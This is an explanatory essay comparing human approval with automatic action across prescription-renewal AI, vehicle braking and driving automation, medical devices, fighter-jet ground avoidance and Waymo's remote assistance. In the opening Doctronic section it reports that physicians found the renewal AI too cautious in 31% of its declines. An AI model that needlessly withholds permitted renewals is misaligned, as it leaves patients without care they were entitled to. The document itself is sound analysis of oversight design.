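In the first of the pilot's three phases, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says this phase covers the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics says it covers the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The pilot therefore starts as an approval design, but physicians would later see most renewals only after the fact or not at all.

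Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and thought it too cautious in 31%.

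Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72 prescriptions, including about two that neither physician approved. It would have referred the other 28 patients to a clinician, about nine of them needlessly. These results are encouraging, but the 97% figure is generous because it counts a case as a success even when the two physicians disagreed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

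More importantly, the reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. According to a memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the programme, a full medical record can show things that a pharmacy's dispensing history doesn't, such as a pregnancy, new kidney disease, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. Physicians who see only the AI's file can't catch what the file leaves out, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI is as safe as a doctor who has the record.

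The office replies that ordinary renewals are seldom so careful, because covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue without much review of recent tests. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. But the office admits that missing information matters most in long-term illness, the kind the pilot treats. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, without making either compulsory.

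The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before the AI renews a blood thinner. It asked Doctronic to delete a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice. It also wanted to exempt renewals from a clause that limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

Utah could improve access without an autonomous AI by extending pharmacists' existing power, letting them grant longer routine renewals with the chatbot's questions as advice. Patients wouldn't have to wait for a prescriber. A person would still decide, and there is time for that because patients can ask for a renewal days before their tablets run out. This would take up pharmacists' time and work only when the pharmacy was open, and nobody has compared it with Doctronic.

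Delay can also have some value. Stanford Law School points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. Faster renewals would remove that opportunity, whether an AI or a pharmacist granted them.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, complaining that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. State officials answered that they vet every company's safety plan thoroughly, and they later set up a joint working group with the board. Federal law adds uncertainty because a state cannot waive it. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

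Seven months into the partnership, in mid-2026, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every case. Utah has expanded the programme anyway. In September, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from treatments people have already approved.

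Doctronic's results so far can't show what patients gain from removing the physician, because that hasn't happened yet. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Users had praised the service's round-the-clock availability, multiple languages and immediate feedback. They had these benefits while a physician still had to authorise each request.

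The second phase would reduce the physicians' work but not eliminate it. If the AI still referred 28 of every 100 requests and Doctronic checked a tenth of the other 72, clinicians would handle about 35. Comparing waiting times in the first two phases would show how much sooner patients get their renewals as a result. If physicians already approve most renewals within an hour, patients will hardly notice the change, and Doctronic will benefit most because it would pay for fewer reviews.

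## Emergencies measured in seconds: warnings compared with automatic action

A prescription renewal that arrives an hour late does little harm, and a clinic can shorten the wait by hiring staff. When a car is about to crash, the delay is the driver's reaction time, which extra staff can't reduce. Carmakers have sold some systems that only warn the driver and others that also brake, often with similar sensors, so comparing their crash records can show how much of the benefit depends on braking without the driver.

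### One second at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its sensor detects a stopped car 25 m ahead. The brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. If *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration and *t* the delay before braking starts, then:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

The second term is the braking distance, which is about 12 m whether the driver or the system brakes, so only the delay differs.

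| Braking starts after | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds (automatic system) | Stops in about 16 m, with 9 m to spare |
| 0.9 seconds (very alert driver) | Stops just short of the other car |
| 1.25 seconds (driver reacting to a warning) | Hits at about 30 km/h |
| 2 seconds (distracted driver) | Hits at 50 km/h, before braking |

There is about 0.9 seconds to avoid this crash. A warning is enough for a few drivers to avoid it, does nothing for some, and helps the rest slow down before impact. Slowing from 50 km/h to 30 removes nearly two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy.

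An earlier warning could replace automatic braking here. The driver who takes 1.25 seconds needs about 29.5 m to stop, so a warning a third of a second sooner would prevent the crash. But the sensor can't always detect the danger that early, because the car ahead may brake suddenly or change lanes and reveal a stopped car. Earlier warnings also go off more often when there is no danger, so drivers learn to ignore them.

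### What warnings achieved on the road

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared cars of the same models with and without these systems in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Cars with warnings alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with both warnings and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Warnings alone therefore achieved about half of the reduction achieved by the two together. A third kind of system, which braked automatically but gave no warnings and worked only at speeds up to 19 mph, reduced these crashes by 43%.

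Buyers had chosen to pay for the systems, and careful drivers may have been more likely to do so. Cicchino also found that cars with warnings were hit from behind 13% less often, even though a forward-facing warning can't directly prevent those crashes. Either the buyers were more careful than average or the warnings led them to brake earlier and more gently.

In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a later study from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), Aukema, Berman and colleagues analysed 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes, using data pooled by carmakers and the US government. They used the number of times cars were hit from behind to estimate their exposure to traffic. For example, if cars with a system rear-end others 50 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended, and cars without it do so 100 times,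 the estimated reduction is 50%. By this measure, warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 16%, and warnings with automatic braking by 49%.

| Reduction in rear-end crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all crashes | 27% | 50% | 54% |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% | 36% |
| Aukema and colleagues, all crashes | 16% | 49% | 33% |
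| Aukema and colleagues, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% | 36% |

The difference in method could explain why warnings look weaker in the newer study. In Cicchino's study, cars with warnings crashed into other vehicles 73% as often as expected and were hit from behind 87% as often as expected. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 84%, a 16% reduction, which matches the PARTS estimate.

However, the PARTS method may exaggerate the benefit of automatic braking. Cicchino found that cars with both warnings and automatic braking were rear-ended 20% more often, perhaps because they stop more abruptly than the driver behind expects. If the same happened in the PARTS data, the true reduction would be about 39% instead of 49%, and warnings alone would have provided about 40% of it. Warnings alone could therefore plausibly provide between a third and a half of the benefit in ordinary cars.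 The comparisons are imperfect because the warning-only systems often came from different manufacturers or model years.

Warnings did as well as automatic braking in the heaviest trucks. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* covered trucks on limited-access highways between 2017 and 2019. Rear-end crashes fell by 44% with warnings alone and 41% with automatic braking, too small a difference to favour either. This may be because professional drivers who sit high above the road see hazards sooner and have longer to react, but the study did not test this. Owners can also add some warning systems to trucks already in use.

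PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) provides the newest estimates, based on equipment records for 98 million vehicles and crash reports from 16 states. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1% overall and fatal or serious ones by 41.8%. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023 models. PARTS did not estimate the effect of warnings alone, because too few newer cars had warnings without automatic braking.

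The same study tested systems for cars that drift out of their lane. A warning alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road, with an estimated reduction of 2%. Adding automatic steering correction raised the estimated reduction to 5.3%. The plausible ranges for the two estimates overlap, and some drivers switch these systems off, so the comparison is weaker than the one for braking.

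Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced crashes by only 8.5%, perhaps because pedestrians are often harder to detect in time than a car ahead.

### When the person cannot respond

In type 1 diabetes, too much insulin can lower blood glucose far enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Many patients wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and sounds an alarm when the level is low. A patient who is awake usually has time to eat some sugar, but one who is asleep may not hear the alarm.

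*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal and colleagues, 2013) reports the ASPIRE In-Home trial, which tested whether an insulin pump should act by itself. All 247 patients had a pump and a glucose sensor, but half also had a feature that stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a set level. Over three months, patients with this feature had 1.5 nighttime episodes of low glucose per week, compared with 2.2 in the other group. Their long-term average glucose was no worse.

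This is close to a matched comparison, since the main difference was whether the pump could stop insulin automatically. The alarms failed to prevent some episodes even though there was usually enough time to respond. A relative who stayed awake could have stopped the insulin instead, but few families could do that every night.

Newer pumps also adjust the dose. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) reports on the iDCL trial, in which 168 patients either used such a pump or adjusted their own insulin with the help of a sensor. The automatic group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

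Much of that benefit probably comes from constant monitoring and adjustment rather than quick reactions. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and no patient would want to approve an adjustment after each one. Patients still enter their meals into the pump, because it can't detect what they are about to eat.

An implanted defibrillator has much less time to act. It treats dangerous heart rhythms, including ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The patient faints within seconds and usually dies within minutes without a shock. In *Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction and Reduced Ejection Fraction*, Moss and colleagues (2002) followed 1,232 patients with damaged hearts for an average of 20 months. The death rate was 14.2% among patients with the implant and 19.8% among those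 without it.

That trial compared the implant with no device, so it can't separate the value of detecting the rhythm from the value of acting on it. A trial of home defibrillators gives some indication of what happens when the device needs a person. The machine recognises the rhythm, but somebody has to fetch it and attach the pads. *Home Use of Automated External Defibrillators for Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (Bardy and colleagues, 2008) reports on 7,001 patients who had survived a heart attack and were randomly assigned either to have a defibrillator at home or to rely on ordinary emergency help. Death rates were almost the same, at 6.4% and 6.5%. Of the 117 deaths at home that a shock might have prevented, only 58 had a witness. These patients were at lower risk than those with implants, so the two trials' death rates are not comparable.

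A wearable defibrillator sounds an alarm before delivering a shock, which gives a conscious patient time to veto it by holding down buttons. A patient who doesn't press the buttons is probably unconscious and needs the shock.

### Pulling up an F-16

Fighter pilots can also be unable to respond. Tight turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and a pilot in cloud or darkness may not know which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

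The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point where it can recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't need to act but can override the system.

The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in the last two months of that year, while the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, the highest published count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the lower one may be older.

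Both organisations helped to develop the system, and no trial has compared pilots with and without it. But in some cases there is little doubt that the pilot would have died without it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because of the system. In 2016, Aviation Week published cockpit footage of such an incident, in which an instructor repeatedly orders the student over the radio to recover. The warning came in time, but the student was unconscious and could not respond to it.

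The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Together with the 75% figure, that implies it could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. This is an estimate, not a measured fall in deaths.

### Choosing before the emergency

People choose when each of these systems may act, and usually keep control the rest of the time.

| System | What it can do alone | Condition set in advance | What the person still controls |
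|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Apply the brakes | A collision is imminent | Steering and ordinary driving |
| Pump that suspends insulin | Stop insulin for up to two hours | Glucose has fallen to a set level | Other doses, and restarting the pump |
| Implanted defibrillator | Deliver a shock or rapid pacing | The heart has beaten too fast for a set time | A doctor sets the thresholds |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Roll upright and pull up | The aircraft will otherwise hit the ground | All other flying, and an override |

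In these emergencies, people may have to let a machine act because they can't react in time, but they can still decide beforehand what it should do. That action is easy to specify because almost everyone would want to avoid hitting the car ahead or flying into the ground. Missile interception allows similarly little time, but it is harder to identify what to shoot at.

The pumps in the iDCL trial have the widest authority of these systems, since they adjust insulin all day. Mistakenly increasing insulin can be more dangerous than mistakenly pausing it. An unnecessary two-hour pause raises glucose, which the patient can correct later, but too much insulin may cause a seizure before anyone notices. A designer can therefore give a pump broad authority to stop insulin while limiting how much it can add.

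### The cost of acting on a false alarm

Sudden braking on a clear road may cause a crash. In 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation into about 3 million Hondas. Carrier Management (2024) reports that NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints of unexpected braking, and reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another 295,125 Hondas, with three reported crashes and eight injuries.

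Software updates may fix some of these problems. In 2022, NHTSA had about 300 reports of Teslas slowing unexpectedly and opened an investigation covering 695,000 cars. Tesla released updates early that year. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

The reported harm is small compared with the likely benefit. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), from IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that published Cicchino's study, estimated that automatic braking on every vehicle would have prevented at least 700,000 US crashes in 2013. With roughly 250 million vehicles on the road, that is about 8,400 crashes prevented a year for every 3 million vehicles. Even if owners reported only one in a hundred of the crashes that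 false braking caused, the Honda total would be 4,700, spread over several years. This comparison leaves out rear-end crashes caused by correct but abrupt stops, which may do more harm than false alarms.

Acting too soon can also be harmful. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss and colleagues (2012) compared settings for implanted defibrillators in 1,500 patients. The usual setting began treatment 2.5 seconds after the heart rate reached 170 beats a minute. Raising the threshold to 200 lowered the risk of unnecessary treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. Many fast rhythms stop without help or are not dangerous, so devices on the usual setting treated patients who didn't need it.

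The F-16's designers faced the same problem, because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, says one design rule was to activate the system only when necessary to prevent a collision. An early intervention could ruin a mission and lead pilots to switch the system off.

Several carmakers and their main trade group make a similar argument against a stricter American braking rule, saying its demanding tests will cause more false braking, as Automotive News reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). The rule requires warnings and automatic braking on all new light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians in the dark. The law behind it calls for the car to alert the driver first and brake if the driver fails to, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety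 Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

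Most new American cars will have automatic braking whatever happens to the federal deadline. Twenty carmakers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But a car can satisfy the pledge if it slows by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, while the federal rule requires it to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph. The delay therefore mainly affects how well the brakes must work at higher speeds and in the dark.

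## Driving: supervising the car compared with replacing the driver

Automatic braking leaves ordinary driving to a person and takes over briefly in an emergency. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed for miles at a time, while the driver watches the road and steps in when the system gets something wrong. Bainbridge argued that people can't do this kind of job well. Many drivers now do it every day, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, so there are crash records for both supervised and driverless cars.

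### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car drives without supervision in some conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

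Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems, and so is Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. Waymo runs taxis at Level 4. A Level 2 car steers without waiting for the driver's approval. The driver can only override it, and the time to do so depends on how much notice the car gives.

### Crash records under partial automation

IIHS (2024) describes two studies of the same Nissan and BMW models. The first, by its affiliate the Highway Loss Data Institute, used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same features had 13% fewer such claims, or 25% fewer if they also had cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation again added no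 clear benefit.

The insurance claims didn't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so low-speed bumps could have hidden a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that benefit in police reports from 17 states. Nissan Rogues with warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues with neither. For Rogues that also had partial automation, the reduction was 62%.

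That gain may not come from partial automation. It was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also largest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only crashes in which a car left its lane, and partial automation made no significant difference to those.

The cars in these studies date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The studies also don't show that partial automation causes more crashes. The system's help may roughly offset the driver's lost attention, or drivers may use it too rarely for either effect to appear.

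### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers usually time drivers' responses to an alert in a simulator. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, though those busy with something else take longer. But if the system fails to detect a hazard, it gives no alert, and the driver has to notice the hazard unprompted.

Federal investigators found that many Tesla drivers did not supervise the car attentively. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. For 109 of them, the agency could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for less than two seconds in eight.

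At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 m in five seconds. It needs about 61 m to stop if it brakes as hard as the car in the earlier example, which leaves the driver about three seconds to start braking. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had probably stopped watching, since slow reactions can't explain most of these cases. But they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

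These figures come only from crashes and leave out every driver who intervened in time, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to play a role.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found similar behaviour in two crashes that killed three people in 2024. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In both cases, the driver of the vehicle ahead had just swerved around the stationary car, so a person who was watching could react to it.

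### When the car gives no notice

Even an attentive supervisor may have too little time to intervene if the car itself creates the danger. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In many of them, Teslas reportedly ran red lights or entered lanes of oncoming traffic. Some cars appear to have stopped at a red light and then driven through it. A driver whose car is waiting correctly has no reason to expect that and may have almost no time to stop it.

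A second investigation concerns sun glare and other conditions that impair FSD's cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either didn't detect the problem or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and moved the investigation to a more detailed stage in March 2026. By Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have affected three of the nine.

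Federal filings list Tesla's Autopilot or FSD as engaged in three more fatal crashes, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

Manufacturers can't be ranked by crash counts, because some learn of their crashes more reliably than others. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes reported to the government since 2021, but its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a message board post and of the other from an investigator's inquiry. The NTSB concludes that many crashes are probably missing from the federal database.

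Tesla says that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the company's statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation. Even if the statistics were accurate and complete, a low crash rate would be evidence only that the car is safe with a driver supervising it, because every mile on FSD (Supervised) has a driver who may have prevented a crash.

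### Watching the driver

Those who favour supervision mainly reply that the car can check whether the driver is paying attention. Older Teslas did this by sensing force on the steering wheel. Newer systems use a camera to follow the driver's eyes and head.

Ford's system had such a camera, and it failed in a different way in each crash. In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's touchscreen, but glanced at the road three times, and each glance reset the timer for the next alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators recreated that position, the camera recorded a person reading a phone as looking at the road.

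Designers can fix the first problem by counting repeated glances. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, reserves its top ratings for cars that detect when a driver has looked away for 10 seconds out of 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system built to that standard would probably have warned him sooner.

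Most systems on sale in early 2024 had weak safeguards. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards of 11 of the first 14 systems tested as poor and one as acceptable. Drivers may object to cameras less than manufacturers fear. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) found that nearly nine in ten owners kept Subaru's camera-based system on most or all of the time.

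Another approach is to give the driver something to do by allowing small steering corrections without switching the system off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The study didn't observe what they did on the road.

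Attention can also decline as drivers get used to a system. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, in which people paid less attention to the road than when driving manually. Two groups behaved worse in the second part of the trial than in the first, while the third was highly distracted throughout. In a separate study, researchers counted how often 14 people new to partial automation triggered a Tesla's warnings during a month of driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* concludes from the two studies that drivers adapt to the rules a system enforces.

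None of these studies measured crashes. Better monitoring would probably have helped in San Antonio, but no one yet knows whether well-monitored drivers crash less with partial automation than without it.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those in police records for all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures and include crashes that were another driver's fault.

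| Worst outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists by 86%.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, and raises the human count to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The other two rows have no such adjustment. Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deployed an airbag fell by the same proportion.

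The choice of which human drivers to compare Waymo with matters more. The average crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a phone, so it is the right comparison for predicting what would happen if Waymo replaced today's drivers. But it can't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive driver in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also lacks public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who do the same job as its cars.

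Other differences could change the result in either direction. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. The adjusted human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the local benchmark, but the reduction is still 65% in Los Angeles.

The results also apply only to the kind of driving Waymo does. Analysts object that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths.

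Given the published data and the size of the difference, Waymo's cars are very likely involved in fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets. The data don't establish how much of that difference requires having no one in the driver's seat.

### How much would a safer driver achieve?

Automatic braking alone could provide only a small part of the gain. Human drivers would have had about 169 rear-end injury crashes. Halving those would prevent about 85, or a tenth of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoided. Even that estimate is too high, because many of the human-driven cars already had automatic braking. Almost half of Waymo's gain came at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404, and where automatic braking has so far been much less effective.

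Insurance claims provide a broader estimate. In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving 2018–2021 models. This implies that drivers of the newer cars had about 20% fewer claims than drivers overall, a reduction roughly a fifth as large as Waymo's. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, and people who buy newer cars may drive differently.

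Most cars don't yet have the safeguards that would deal with drunkenness, speeding and distraction directly. An alcohol interlock stops a drunk person from starting the car, a speed limiter holds it to the legal limit, and driver monitoring warns someone who looks away. These devices set limits on the driver in advance but still let the person drive.

The Philadelphia crash shows how several of these measures could work together. The Ford's driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. An alcohol interlock might have prevented the trip. At 45 mph, the car would have had about 60% less kinetic energy, and the NTSB found that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help. Ford's speed assistance was optional and could allow up to 20 mph over the limit. NHTSA has missed the legal deadline for a rule requiring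 new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving.

Nobody has measured how many crashes all these safeguards would prevent together. Adding up their separate benefits would overstate the total, because the same driver may be drunk, speeding and distracted. To match Waymo, they would have to prevent 95% of crashes with serious injuries, which seems unlikely, since sober and attentive people also misjudge gaps and fail to see cyclists. If the safeguards prevented half of these crashes, they would achieve about 53% of Waymo's reduction (50 ÷ 95).

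### A comparison that would settle it

No matched comparison exists. Waymo's cars differ from ordinary ones in their sensors, software and speed, as well as in who makes the decisions. A trial could separate the effects of these differences by randomly assigning volunteers in the same cities to four kinds of car.

| Car | Who drives | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new car | The volunteer | The car can brake in an emergency |
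| The same, with an interlock, speed limiter, driver monitoring and warnings from Waymo's sensors | The volunteer | The safeguards limit the driver |
| Waymo's car, supervised | The software | The volunteer can take over |
| Waymo's car, driverless | The software | Nobody in the car can take over |

Comparing the first two would show how much safety can improve with a person still driving. Because the last two would use identical software and sensors, comparing them would show whether supervisors prevent more crashes than they cause.

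A thousand volunteers in each group, driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover 10 million miles in each kind of car. At the rates Waymo reports, ordinary drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance and driverless cars about seven. If the safeguards halved the number for human drivers to 19, the trial could probably distinguish that from seven. It would be far too small to compare serious injuries, since only about two would be expected even among ordinary drivers. It would also need to run for the full year, because the Volvo trial suggests that attention changes within weeks.

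Waymo has some experience with the third arrangement because it puts trained specialists behind the wheel when it tests new vehicles, but their record would be a poor guide to how ordinary owners would behave. People who drink and drive might also avoid a monitored trial, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

### Mobility and saved labour

Another benefit of driverless cars, mobility for people who can't drive, doesn't depend on whether the cars crash less. A blind person can't supervise a Level 2 car, so a car that takes them somewhere alone must work without a driver. In Waymo's announcements, a federation of blind people in Texas welcomes a service that reliably accepts guide dogs, and an epilepsy charity describes a new way for its community to travel independently.

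A taxi with a human driver can take the same people to the same places. Removing the driver lets passengers travel without anyone else in the car, and might lower fares or make more cars available when drivers are scarce. Waymo cites a study of young people on summer internships, in which reported stress fell from 86% to 43% when they could commute in its cars, but free rides with a human driver might have helped them as much.

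The second benefit is saved labour. Partial automation makes driving less tiring, but it still occupies a person for the whole journey. A taxi firm saves a driver's wages only if it removes the driver, and its total labour costs fall only if the remote staff who support the cars cost less than the drivers did.

### Remote assistance and the San Francisco outage

Through remote assistance, a Waymo car in an unusual situation can request information from a person at another site while its software continues to drive. This reverses the usual advisory design, in which the software advises and a person decides. Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, so its crash record reflects the performance of a system that includes people.

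Sometimes, though, the car asks for confirmation and waits. This approval design failed on a large scale on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally ask a person to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

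The reviewers didn't need to be slow for this to happen. If requests arrive together, the last car waits for roughly:

number of requests × time per request ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose ten people answer requests from cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. A single car gets its answer in 30 seconds, but if 300 cars send requests at once, the last one gets its answer after 15 minutes. Each decision still takes 30 seconds, but most cars wait longer to reach a person.

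Remote assistance saves labour by sharing a few people among many driverless cars, which works as long as the cars rarely need help at the same moment. A power cut gives them all the same difficulty at once, and hiring enough people for the worst day would use up some of the savings. Ordinary traffic doesn't have this problem because every car has its own driver.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it reduced the need for them by sending cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. One decision made beforehand can replace thousands of separate approvals, but if that decision is wrong, every car may make the same mistake.

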